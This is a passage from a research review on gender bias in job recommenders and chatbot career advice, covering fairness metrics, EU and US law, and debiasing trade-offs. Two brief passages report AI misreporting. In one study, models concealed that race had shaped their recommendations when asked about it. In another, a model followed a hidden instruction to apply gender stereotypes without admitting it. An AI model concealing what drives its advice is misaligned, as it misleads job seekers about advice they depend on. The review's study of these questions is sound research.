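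Nobody can check the labels, because Criteo doesn't have users' actual gender. Browsing probably also influenced which ads people saw, so the gaps could be too large, as in the example with the page. The gaps are best read as differences between people with different shopping habits.

The largest gap arose before the system chose a job ad. People with a female label make up 53.6% of Criteo's wider advertising data but only 39.2% of the job campaign, so they were about 56% as likely as people with a male label to enter the campaign. In the released data, which Criteo balanced between the two labels, 64% of the ads shown to people with a female label were for senior jobs, compared with 69% for people with a male label. Reordering the job ads within the campaign could close this gap in senior job ads, but not the gap in who enters the campaign.

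Vladimirova and colleagues trained models to predict clicks and measured how far the average prediction for senior jobs differed between the two labels. Their utility score is higher when a model ranks the ads people clicked above the others. The adjusted score gives extra weight to groups the campaign under-represents.

| Model | Gap in predicted clicks | Utility | Adjusted utility |
|---|---|---|---|
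| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 0.01009 | 0.01245 |
| XGBoost without the gender label | 0.00278 | 0.01017 | 0.01276 |
| XGBoost with the gender label | 0.00323 | 0.01037 | 0.01236 |

Removing the label narrowed the gap by 14%, lowered utility by 2% and raised adjusted utility by 3%. With a simpler model, adding a fairness penalty narrowed the gap further but made predictions worse, though moderate penalties slightly improved the utility scores. In some tests, the penalty helped even when applied to only part of the training data, so a platform might need labels for only some of its users.

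These results are weak evidence that fairness reduces utility only slightly. A model that gives everyone the same prediction gets 97% of the best model's utility, so the score barely distinguishes a useful recommender from a useless one. The table also comes from a single run.

### What European law allows and requires

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems used for recruitment as high-risk, including those used "to place targeted job advertisements". This probably covers personalised job recommenders. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people, as personalised recommenders do.

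Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act doesn't specify how large a gender gap may be. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them for recruitment systems to 2 December 2027. The amending law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), and took effect three days later.

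The same law changed the rule on using sensitive data to look for bias. The original Act allowed this only for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) says it is now allowed for all AI systems and models, but only where strictly necessary. The new rule, Article 4a, applies to the "special categories" of data in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives race and health as examples.

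Gender is not among the categories in Article 9, which covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. A job board therefore doesn't normally need to rely on Article 4a to record users' gender and check its recommendations for a gender gap. It still has to follow the GDPR's ordinary rules, which include having a legal basis, telling users the purpose and collecting no more data than it needs. Article 4a matters if the board also wants to check combinations such as gender and race, or if its data reveal something like a person's medical transition.

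Even if a system may legally measure a gap between women and men, whether it may treat them differently to close that gap is a separate legal question. EU law allows some positive action for the under-represented sex, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for public jobs. The ruling may not apply to job recommendations, because showing someone an extra vacancy disadvantages other people much less than denying them a job.

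### The American position

In the United States, a gender gap and its correction can both create legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers and employment agencies to treat people differently because of sex (disparate treatment). It also prohibits disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, unless the employer can show that the practice is job-related and necessary. A recommender that shows women fewer engineering jobs might lead to a disparate-impact claim, while re-ranking that uses each person's gender to close the gap might lead to a disparate-treatment claim. Job boards' liability is less clear than employers' because it may depend on whether a board counts as an employment agency.

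Section 703(l) comes close to describing re-ranking. It forbids those covered by the law to adjust scores or use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests on the basis of sex when selecting or referring candidates. LinkedIn's method leaves the scores unchanged but can place a lower-scoring woman above a higher-scoring man, or the reverse. It is unclear whether a relevance score counts as a test. The provision fits job recommendations less well, because there the system ranks jobs rather than candidates.

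The Supreme Court's decisions are mixed. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed an employer to consider sex as one factor in promotions to jobs that few women held. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about race, it ruled that an employer could not discard test results to avoid a disparate impact without strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), it confirmed that men and other majority groups must meet the same standard of proof as everyone else when they claim discrimination.

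In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The order could not repeal Title VII, so individuals could still bring disparate-impact claims themselves. But it reduced the pressure on companies to correct gender gaps, while using gender to correct them remained risky. That favors methods that use gender labels only to measure gaps or train the system, not to decide what a particular person sees.

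## Language models that recommend jobs

Some job seekers ask a chatbot what work to look for instead of using a job board. The language model behind a chatbot writes job titles word by word instead of scoring a set of vacancies. It learns about work mostly from general text such as web pages, not from records of clicks and hires, so it can absorb stereotypes in that text about who does which job. Developers then tune the model on examples of good answers, which can weaken these stereotypes or add others. If a platform trains the model further on its own users' applications, as LinkedIn does, the model also picks up the bias in those data.

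A first name, a pronoun or a passing remark in a chat can reveal a user's gender, or lead the model to infer one. Deleting a gender field can't prevent this, because a chat doesn't have one.

### From a remark to a suggestion

Suppose a user writes that they have lost an office job and love clothing design, and asks what to apply for. The model splits the message into words and word fragments, called tokens, and gives each an embedding. Its layers then mix information between the tokens. By the last layer, the numbers the model uses to predict its next word depend on the whole message, including the hobby.

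*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether a user's presumed gender can be read from a language model's internal numbers. The researchers built 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, and ran them through three small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B). At several points they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" and read the model's internal numbers with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on introductions in which users either stated their gender or gave no information about it. Remarks stereotypically linked to one gender shifted all three models toward that gender, sometimes even when the user had stated a different one at the start. In one example, Gemma treated a man who talked about clothing design as a woman.

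The model then gives every possible next token a probability. For example, the first suggestion might start with "sales" 22% of the time and "administrative" 20% of the time without the hobby, and the reverse with it. A chatbot that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would then suggest administrative work first 2 percentage points more often with the hobby. A chatbot that always picks the most likely token would switch from sales to administrative work every time, just as ranking turned a small gap in scores into a large gap in recommendations in the invented population. The chosen word also becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the rest, so a list that opens with an administrative job will probably continue with similar ones.

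Neplenbroek and colleagues measured which gender the models inferred, not which jobs they suggested, so it is plausible that the inferred gender affects the suggestions, but their study doesn't demonstrate it. A hobby can also be a good reason to suggest a job, such as one in fashion for a user who likes clothing design. Suggesting part-time reception work because the user is probably a woman would be unjustified.

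The best evidence that such cues affect recommendations comes from a study of race that covered universities and neighbourhoods instead of jobs. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent about 120,000 invented requests to seven models, including GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When users stated their race, the models usually recommended places where more people of that race lived or studied. When users only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, the recommendations showed a smaller but consistent shift in the same direction. Dialect made little difference.

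The researchers then asked the models whether race had influenced the recommendations, and the answers tended to obscure that it had. If the same is true of gender, a woman can't find out by asking the chatbot whether her gender affected its career advice. Users who gave no clues about their race got answers resembling those White users got, so leaving out the clues did not make the answers neutral.

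### The laid-off friend

Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) ran the first widely reused test of gender in chatbots' job suggestions, in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5, which then ran ChatGPT, and Meta's LLaMA 65B to suggest jobs for a friend who had just been laid off. They referred to the friend as "he" or "she" and mentioned that the friend might have to return to one of 20 countries. They used three wordings of the request and collected 50 answers for each combination of wording, gender and country, or 1,000 per gender for each wording.

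Both models suggested assistant and administrative roles more often for women, and trades such as plumbing and welding more often for men. In two of the three wordings, GPT-3.5 suggested driving, warehouse, labouring and delivery jobs to men over 20 percentage points more often than to women. LLaMA's largest gender gap for any type of job was under 10 points. Nationality sometimes made a much larger difference than gender. In two of the wordings, GPT-3.5 suggested jobs from a group centred on software and quality engineering in under 15% of answers for Mexicans, but in over 90% for every other nationality.

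The wording of the request mattered too. Across the three wordings of the same request, GPT-3.5's probability of suggesting a given type of job had an average standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points, so a gap measured with a single prompt is weak evidence. The requests also left out the friend's skills, education and last job, so the model had almost no information besides the pronoun and the country. A CV would give the model much more information, and gender might then matter less.

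### Tests on later models

*Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues, 2025) extended the laid-off-friend test to 25 countries, three languages and non-binary pronouns. The researchers ran 300,000 prompts on five models of seven or eight billion parameters, all based on Meta's Llama 2 or Llama 3. The most useful comparison is between Llama 3 and Llama 3 Instruct, the same model tuned to follow instructions. Llama 3 often associated pronouns with stereotypical occupations, while Llama 3 Instruct suggested each group of occupations in similar proportions across genders.

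This is the clearest evidence that later tuning can reduce the bias a model gets from general text. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Llama 3 produced only 7,837 job suggestions in English, against 281,124 from the tuned version, and smaller samples look more uneven by chance. The study also uses a form of parity as its standard, counting only an even distribution as unbiased.

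Further training on a language without gendered pronouns did not help in the same way. Latxa, a version of Llama 2 further trained on Basque, made suggestions that were further from an even gender split than Llama 2's, by up to four times in one setting. However, the researchers prompted Latxa only in English, which may have limited the effect of its Basque training. They also found that a model could look balanced when measured by gender alone but still suggest low-status, stereotypically female jobs to women from particular countries, such as Costa Rica and Morocco.

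*Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 through the ChatGPT website in August and September 2025. The researchers submitted each of 24 invented profiles three times. The profiles described Italian graduates under 35, half of them women, each with a stated gender, a broad field of experience and a junior or senior level. GPT-5 suggested human-resources jobs in 5 of the 36 answers for women and 1 of the 36 for men, and operations, technical and manufacturing jobs in 3 for women and 6 for men. The overall difference in job titles between women and men was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

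That does not show that GPT-5 gives women and men the same advice. If it suggested some type of job to 15% of women and 5% of men, a test with 36 answers per gender would miss the difference more often than not. GPT-5 also had to describe each person with three adjectives, and these did differ significantly by gender (p = 0.002). Women got relational or emotional words such as "empathetic" 27 times and men 11 times, while men got leadership words such as "ambitious" 25 times and women 13 times. The calculation treats the adjectives as independent, but each profile produced nine of them, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

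GPT-5 seems to be the newest model tested for gender gaps in occupation advice. None of these results describes the chatbots people were using at the end of 2026.

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* reports on 80,000 queries to four models about job negotiations, in which only the candidate's name and pronouns changed. All four recommended lower salary targets for women, by $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). They also prioritized remote work and parental leave more for women, and stock options more for men. In screening, the direction of the bias varies. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, had six small open models choose between an equally qualified man and woman for 332,044 Indian job ads, and the share of women chosen ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma 2. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI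 Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), a study published in *PNAS* in November 2026 used six models to write 35,280 CVs for 98 occupations, then examined how software scored them. The average gender gap was close to zero because opposite gaps cancelled out, as Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School explains in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

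### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to avoid bias. Job seekers can do this themselves, without access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled 300 users from CareerBuilder data, gave each model ten jobs from each user's history and asked for five more job titles.

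In the neutral version of the request, the recommendations are for "this user". Other versions replace those words with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". Other studies state such characteristics outright, including FairWork, a 2025 framework for evaluating job recommenders built on language models. Rotar and colleagues consider implicit cues more realistic because job seekers rarely state their gender.

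They compared the plain request with three fairness instructions:

- The role instruction describes the model as an unbiased recommender that does not discriminate by gender, age or other sensitive attributes.
- The general instruction asks it to reflect on potential biases and to be fair to every group.
- The specific instruction asks for recommendations that are not biased with regard to a named attribute, such as gender.

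The study's abstract reports that these instructions improve fairness by up to 74%, but that figure is for age, using Llama with the general instruction. For gender, most of the instructions made the measured disparity worse.

| Gender disparity in job suggestions | No instruction | Role | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.061 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.027 |
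| Mistral 7B | 0.106 | 0.158 | 0.129 | 0.080 |

The disparity rose in seven of the nine cases. Only the specific instruction lowered it, in Llama and Mistral, but the same instruction nearly tripled it in Gemma. Mistral's improvement disappeared when the researchers compared job titles by meaning instead of by exact match. The disparity was then 0.075 without an instruction and 0.078 with the specific one.

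To calculate these figures, Rotar and colleagues compare each pronoun's list with the neutral list for the same person. They divide the number of titles the two lists share by the number of distinct titles across both. If the "him" list is identical to the neutral list, its similarity is 1. If the "her" and "them" lists each share four of their five titles with the neutral list, each has a similarity of 4/6, or 0.67. The researchers average each pronoun's similarity over all users. The disparity is the highest average minus the lowest, which is 0.33 in this example.

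The disparity measures whether some pronouns move the suggestions further from the neutral list than others. It doesn't compare women's suggestions with men's. Suppose the "her" and "him" lists both keep three neutral titles, but "her" adds two secretarial jobs and "him" adds two trades. Both lists have a similarity of 3/7 to the neutral list, so the disparity is zero despite the stereotype. It would also be zero if an instruction made every list completely different from the neutral one. Rotar and colleagues point out that such complete differences explain some of their near-zero scores for age in a parallel test on news recommendations.

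Every version of a request lists the same ten earlier jobs, so the disparity doesn't measure the effect of a woman's job history, such as when the model suggests more office jobs because she has held only office jobs. An attribute-swap audit doesn't measure this effect either.

Rotar and colleagues did not establish why the instructions backfired in Gemma. Mentioning bias or gender may give the pronoun more influence on the answer. In the news test, the specific instruction combined with "her" produced noticeably more stories about women's achievements and women's sports, while the lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. The researchers couldn't run the same check on jobs because few job titles contain gendered words.

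The 74% figure for age also needs some caution. A college student and a senior citizen may reasonably want different jobs, so not all of the disparity that the instruction removed was unfair. The instruction also made Llama's suggestions less similar in meaning to other jobs in people's records. The study's text and its accuracy table are inconsistent about which instruction had which effect, so the drop in similarity for the four age-related roles could be either 8% to 13% or 21% to 36%.

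*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers instructed the model to suggest careers based only on a person's experience and skills. They put this instruction in the system prompt, which a chatbot's operator writes and users normally don't see. The model wrote 400 career plans for women and 400 for men, from short biographies that differed only in name and pronouns. Occupations that are more than 60% male made up 67.5% of the suggestions for women and the same share for men.

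The women and men therefore got male-dominated occupations at the same rate. The study didn't test the model without a system prompt, so it doesn't show whether the instruction caused this result. A second system prompt told the model to follow gender stereotypes without admitting it, and female-dominated occupations then made up 93.5% of the suggestions for women. An operator's hidden instruction can evidently affect the advice greatly.

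In the same experiment, Hossain and colleagues tested whether the bias carries over into what people write. They had 123 students, some working alone and some with one of the two versions of the model, write career plans for the people in the biographies. They then measured the share of sentences about achievement and independence, as opposed to warmth and cooperation. Among students who worked alone, this share was 12 percentage points higher in plans for men than in plans for women. The gap was 24 points with the stereotyping model and 3 points with the neutral one. Each group had only about 20 plans per gender, so it is uncertain whether the neutral model made the students' writing more even-handed.

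In the *PNAS* study of CV screening, asking the models to be neutral did almost nothing, and asking them to favor women overcorrected, changing the scores by more than 20%, according to Carrasco Farré's summary in SMC España. Because the effect of a fairness instruction varies so much, anyone who relies on one needs to test it with the exact model, task and wording they will use.

### Correcting the model without retraining it

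Other ways to debias a language model include further training on augmented data and learning a sequence of numbers to place before each prompt. Rotar and colleagues note that these methods require a lot of computing power and access to the model's weights. A 2026 method by Li and colleagues avoids compute-intensive retraining, but Rotar and colleagues class it as a method for item fairness, which concerns the things a system recommends. It might help employers whose ads rarely appear, but it does not address gaps between female and male job seekers.

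Neplenbroek and colleagues tried correcting how the model represents a user's gender. They used their probe's weights to find the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to each gender, then shifted those numbers toward the user's stated gender while the model processed the conversation. This counteracted the effect of stereotypical remarks without changing the model's weights, but it requires access to the internal numbers, which ordinary users of a commercial chatbot don't have.

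For job advice, this would correct the model's mistakes about a user's gender but not its stereotypes about which jobs suit that gender. The man who likes clothing design would no longer get suggestions aimed at women, but he might get suggestions aimed at men, and a woman would still get those aimed at women. The probe also has a category for users who have given no information about their gender. Shifting the numbers toward that category might work better for job advice, although the model's default suggestions could still suit one gender better than the other.

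## What parity costs in accuracy, and who bears the cost

The best evidence on how much accuracy a job recommender loses through debiasing comes from MUSE, because Bied and colleagues could check the debiased system against jobs that people got. At the strongest debiasing setting they tried, recall@20 fell from 35.1% to 33.5%, with a slightly larger drop for women than for men. Many other studies report a smaller loss or none. How much these losses matter depends on whether past hires are a good standard for judging recommendations, and on what parity is supposed to achieve.

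### The MUSE experiment

Bied and colleagues retrained MUSE's ranking stage against an adversary trained to predict gender from the embeddings. A larger penalty weight, λ, puts more emphasis on hiding gender. They did not change the retrieval stage, which picks the 1,000 ads to rank. In the table, the gap is how much less often the top ad was in a male-dominated occupation for women than for men. The conditional gap compares women and men with the same search criteria and qualifications.

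| λ | Recall@20, all | Recall@20, women | Recall@20, men | Adversary's accuracy | Gap | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 36.6% | 33.3% | Not given | 23.6 points | 5.8 points |
| 0.001 | 34.6% | 36.0% | 33.0% | 85% | 4.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.01 | 34.6% | 36.1% | 32.9% | 78% | 4.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 34.2% | 35.6% | 32.7% | 57% | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |
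| 1 | 33.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 53% | 4.7 points | 1.2 points |

The weakest penalty produced nearly all of the improvement, cutting the gap by 81% while lowering recall by half a point. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger lowered recall by another 1.1 points and didn't narrow the gap further. The other gaps followed the same pattern. Women's top ads offered 1.9 fewer hours a week than men's without the penalty, 0.35 fewer at the weakest setting and 0.31 fewer at the strongest. On these figures, a developer who wants to narrow the gaps has no reason to use a penalty weight above 0.001, the weakest tested. A smaller weight might be enough, but the researchers didn't test any between 0 and 0.001.

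The adversary's accuracy is a poor measure of how different the recommendations are. At the weakest setting, it still identified gender 85% of the time, although most of the gap had gone. At the strongest, its accuracy was 53%, no better than labelling everyone a woman, because women were 53% of the people hired. Hiding the remaining information about gender lowered recall without making the recommendations any more alike.

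The gap never closed, probably because the correction applied only to ranking. The retrieval step had already picked different sets of 1,000 ads for women and men, and reordering two different sets usually doesn't make the results match.

Part of the first drop may reflect a change in measurement. The published p-values imply that the standard error of the gap in distance from home was about 0.10 km without the penalty and 0.02 km with it. For the same number of people, this would mean that the distances varied only a fifth as much from person to person. The gaps in occupation, contracts, hours and fit to people's wishes also shrank to about a fifth of their earlier size. It is hard to see how the top ads could have become so uniform while recall barely moved. The figures for the corrected systems may average over a different set of ads. The published results don't settle this, but the uncertainty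 doesn't affect the comparison among the four penalty weights or the recall figures.

Recall covers all 41,787 people hired in the test period, but the gender gaps cover only the 25,783 who had comparable counterparts of the other gender. Some of the lost recall may therefore come from people with very gender-typical profiles, who are left out of the gap figures.

### Who lost recall

At the strongest setting, recall fell by 1.8 points for women and 1.3 for men. With 22,291 women and 19,496 men in the data, about 400 fewer women and 250 fewer men had the job they actually got in their top 20 recommendations. Recall fell more for women than for men at all four settings. But the difference at the strongest setting is only half a point, and Bied and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so it could be due to chance.

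If it is real, distance may be part of the explanation. The researchers had suggested that women's choices are easier to predict because women tend to take jobs close to home. A strong preference for nearby jobs is also a clue to gender, so adversarial training would push the model to ignore it, making its predictions of women's choices less accurate. Nobody has tested this. The method does not distinguish clues that reflect a request, such as part-time hours, from clues the person never meant as a request, such as the number of children. Bied and colleagues leave a version that targets only the conditional gap to later work.

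Women's recall was still higher than men's after the correction, but the gap shrank from 3.3 points to 2.8. A developer who defined fairness as equal recall would count that as progress, even though recall fell for both women and men.

### Why other studies find almost no cost

The results disagree less when the penalties are of similar strength. Islam and colleagues chose a penalty weight that kept NDCG within 2% of the uncorrected model's, so they were bound to report a small loss in accuracy. MUSE's weakest penalty lowered recall by 1.4% of its original value, and its strongest lowered it by 4.6%.

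The loss in measured accuracy also depends on how many options the system chooses from. When a system suggests 5 of 17 careers, the right one can slip from first place to fifth without changing the hit ratio. MUSE picks 20 ads from 1,000, so a similar disturbance to the ranking is more likely to push the right job off the list.

Some tests also rank the right answer against only a random sample of competitors, which hides losses in accuracy. For college majors, Islam and colleagues used 100 of the 168 alternatives. If a correction pushes someone's major from 5th place to 15th, on average only about 8 of the 14 majors above it will be in the sample, so it comes about 9th and still counts as a hit in the top ten. The effect would be much larger with 1,000 job ads, where a job that fell from 10th place to 60th would fall only from about 2nd to 7th against 100 sampled competitors.

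The change in accuracy also depends on the uncorrected model. If that model has memorised chance patterns, almost any constraint may improve its predictions, and that gain can offset the accuracy lost to fairness. Islam and colleagues' full method is much more accurate than a network without pre-training, but hardly differs in accuracy from the pre-trained network. MUSE learned from 241,715 hires, so it probably had less of this error to remove.

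In the FairJob data on job ads, people clicked on fewer than 0.7% of the ads, so the utility score barely differs between a trained model and one that makes the same prediction for everyone. Vladimirova and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between fairness and utility depends on context, but a score this insensitive might not show a real loss.

Most of the evidence isn't about jobs. Of the studies that Vassøy and Langseth surveyed, 27 used MovieLens film data, two used the Facebook data on majors and one used the Dutch recruitment data. They also found that researchers seldom compared their methods with other fairness methods, so it's hard to tell whether a small loss of accuracy is due to a good method or an easy test.

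### When a lower score is not a loss

Recall measures how often the system recommends the job a person went on to get without its help, so a recommender scores lower when it suggests a suitable job that the person never came across. The lost recall therefore doesn't measure a reduction in access to employment, although Bied and colleagues describe it that way.

Suppose 100 women found work, 90 in offices and 10 as electricians. Each recommendation list has room for one job. Of the 90 office workers, 15 would have preferred to be electricians and could have got such a job, but never saw one advertised. The table compares three systems.

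| System | Recommendation | Recall@1 | Effect on the women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The kind of job each woman took | 100% | 15 miss a job they would prefer |
| B | As A, but electrical work for those 15 | 85% | All 100 see the job that suits them best |
| C | As A, but electrical work for 15 other office workers | 85% | 30 miss the job they would prefer |

System B serves the women best and System C serves them worst, yet both have a recall of 85%. MUSE's loss of 1.6 points could come from changes like those in B, those in C, or a mixture.

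Vassøy and Langseth make the same criticism of recommender research in general. Tests on old data can usually credit a system only for recommending items that people are already known to like, and none of the studies they surveyed tested a system on live users.

There is a reasonable argument on the other side. In the job-search model that Bied and colleagues published in 2026, the value of showing someone an ad is approximately

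chance of applying and being hired × (1 + chance of applying / 2)

Even with the system that drew the most applications, job seekers had an estimated chance of only 0.4% per ad of applying, which makes the last factor 1.002. Ranking ads by the chance that they lead to a hire is therefore almost the same as ranking them by their value to the job seeker. If so, a system that gets worse at predicting hires probably also becomes less useful to job seekers.

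However, this argument depends on predicting the chance of a hire if the person sees the ad, while past hires come only from ads that people found and chose to pursue. The model also assumes that people know their chances. In an earlier model, Bied and colleagues allow women and men to misjudge their chances in different ways. If women underestimate their chances in electrical work, past hires understate how good a recommendation it is for them.

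Reweighting the data can compensate for the low share of women in a job campaign, but not for the jobs those women never saw. Vladimirova and colleagues multiply each click by its group's share of the wider advertising data divided by its share of the job campaign. A click from someone labeled female then counts 53.6/39.2 = 1.37 times, and a click from someone labeled male counts 0.76 times.

### The case for parity

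Supporters of parity can accept lower recall to avoid repeating old patterns. If past hires reflect discrimination, a system that matches them less closely may be working as intended. Parity also doesn't require knowing what people want, which is an advantage if social pressure has shaped their wishes.

Vladimirova and colleagues use parity for job ads. They reject equal opportunity because it preserves the existing bias when a system offers people something useful, such as a job lead. They read the laws on housing and job ads as governing how often each group sees an ad, regardless of how likely each group is to respond.

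But parity only requires that two groups match, so a system can achieve it by making one group's list worse. With neural fair collaborative filtering, computer science, medicine, law and finance dropped out of the men's most common suggestions without entering the women's. Something similar could have happened with MUSE, because its results show only the gaps between men and women, not the figures for each group. The gap in male-dominated occupations could have narrowed because women saw more of these jobs or because men saw fewer. The gap in how well the top ad fitted people's stated wishes fell from 0.028 to 0.004, either because women's ads fitted better or because men's fitted worse.

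### Allowing differences that people want

*From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* argues that parity is too strict and limits accuracy, and proposes standards based on what people would choose. *Preference-Informed Fairness* applies this idea to individuals, using the example of a careers fair. Three equally qualified graduates each have a different favourite among three employers. If equally qualified people must get the same outcome, the organiser can't give each graduate an interview with their favourite. The best option is a lottery that gives each graduate a one-in-three chance of that interview.

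Envy-freeness, the condition that nobody prefers another person's outcome, allows all three graduates to have their favourite. If a fourth graduate with much lower grades also wants the first employer but gets no interview, she or he envies the first graduate. The arrangement is then no longer envy-free, although few people would call it discrimination.

Preference-informed fairness permits both decisions. Let π(i) and π(j) be what two people receive, d(i, j) the difference in their qualifications, and D the difference between two outcomes. For every pair, there must be some alternative p for person i such that

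D(p, π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), and i likes π(i) at least as much as p

If i and j are equally qualified, d is zero, so p has to be exactly what j receives, and the rule requires that i not envy j. The more their qualifications differ, the looser the rule becomes.

Among comparable people, the strongest penalty cut the extra distance from home to the jobs in women's top ads from 0.5 km to 0.1 km, which is close to parity. But women had applied for jobs nearer home than men did, and if that reflects what they want, their top ads should be for nearer jobs than men's.

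The rule can still allow bad outcomes because it limits envy without requiring that anyone be well served. *Preference-Informed Fairness* proves this with an example that carries over easily to a job board. Suppose everyone wants permanent jobs, but the board earns more by showing women temporary care work and men temporary warehouse work, neither of which anyone wants. No one envies anyone else, so the board satisfies the rule. If it had to show everyone the same jobs, it would earn most by showing permanent ones, and everyone would be better off.

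The paper's version for groups is weaker still. It holds men's recommendations fixed and allows a gap if every woman likes her recommendation at least as much as the one she would get under some arrangement with parity. In the invented population, the system recommends engineering to 80 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women, and omits it for 8 of the 10 female engineers. If only the engineers want the recommendation, the rule allows this 60-point gap. Parity would mean showing engineering to 80 women and leaving out 20, who could include the same 8 engineers. Those 8 are therefore no worse off now than under that arrangement, and the other women who don't see engineering don't want it.

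*Preference-Informed Fairness* acknowledges that the rule takes the available outcomes as given and assumes the decision-maker knows people's preferences. A system that estimates a minority's preferences less accurately could introduce new bias. The paper also accepts that society may sometimes want equal treatment even against people's wishes.

In one of the paper's examples, a parent is qualified for a well-paid technology job but is more interested in ads for children's toys. Under the stricter rule, the parent must see the job ad as often as an equally qualified person without children. The paper describes this as too restrictive, but someone worried about job ads on social networks might want it, because mothers who browse for toys could otherwise see fewer technology jobs.

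### Telling a real loss from a scoring artefact

Some of the missing evidence would not need an experiment. Bied and colleagues already score how well each person's top ad fits their stated wishes. Comparing the average scores for women and for men before and after debiasing would show whether the new top ads were still the kind of job people had asked for. A clear fall would suggest a real loss. Steady scores would make an artefact more likely, though they would not show whether employers would hire these people.

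A live test could better show whether the loss in accuracy is real or mostly an artefact. A job board could randomly assign job seekers to see either the original list or the debiased one, and ask both groups to rate some ads from each list. If the loss is real, people should rate the replacement ads lower, and those shown the debiased list should apply for fewer jobs. The board would need to report results separately for women and men, because an average could hide a loss for one sex.

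Recent work on job data has not included such a test. In their field experiments, Bied and colleagues asked people to rate the first two ads out of ten and recorded clicks, applications and hires. None of the systems they compared had a gender correction, and they list sex among the inputs to their machine-learning system. They suggest applying fairness constraints after ranking as a promising next step. Kaya and Bogers measured the gender balance of candidates in Denmark, but not the cost of correcting it. The balance improved as recruiters put more effort into candidates' CVs, which hints that careful selection and gender balance can be compatible, at least when people do the selecting.

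Hires would be the most convincing outcome, but they are too rare for a trial of ordinary size. Bied and colleagues estimate that about one recommended ad in 10,000 leads to a hire, so a person who sees ten ads has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hired through one. A trial would need over six million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall in that rate. Clicks are much more common, with even the lowest-scoring system in the 2022 experiment getting clicks on 4.2% of its ads. At that rate, about 14,000 people per group would be enough if clicks were independent, but the real number would be higher because one person's clicks tend to be related. The 2023 experiment divided 30,973 participants among six systems. A trial of about that size with only two groups might detect a 5% fall in clicks, but not in hires.

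## How people respond to debiased recommendations

Showing women more engineering jobs only helps if they act on the suggestions. Only one published experiment appears to have given people career suggestions from either a gender-debiased system or an uncorrected one and compared their reactions. Participants accepted fewer of the debiased suggestions, and the researchers concluded that users prefer biased advice. But the two systems differed in more than the gender correction, so the evidence for that conclusion is weak. Field experiments with job recommendations are much larger and measure real applications and hires, but none appears to have tested a gender correction.

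### The college-major experiment

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Do Humans Prefer Debiased AI Algorithms?* (2022), recruited 202 students at an American university, about half of them women. Each student rated 48 well-known items, such as books and brands. A recommender then used these ratings to suggest three college majors out of 1,380. It was trained on the Facebook likes and declared majors of 16,619 other people.

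The researchers randomly assigned women and men to one of two systems. The "gender-aware" system used a separate model for each gender, trained only on that gender's data. The debiased system was trained on data from both genders and subtracted the gender direction from each student's embedding. The five students who were non-binary or did not give their gender used the debiased system.

Students said whether they would consider each recommended major as a possible future career. "Yes" scored 1, "I don't know" 0.5 and "no" 0. The average was 0.372 for the gender-aware system and 0.279 for the debiased one (p < 0.01). Over three majors, the difference adds up to 0.28 points per student, or about one extra "yes" for every three or four students. Neither system did well, since the average would have been 0.5 if every student had answered "I don't know" to every major. The p-value may be too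 low, because each student rated three majors and the test may have treated all 606 answers as independent.

Students who used the gender-aware system were also slightly more willing to use it again (3.47 against 3.20 on a five-point scale) and to recommend it to friends (3.52 against 3.27). Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5% level.

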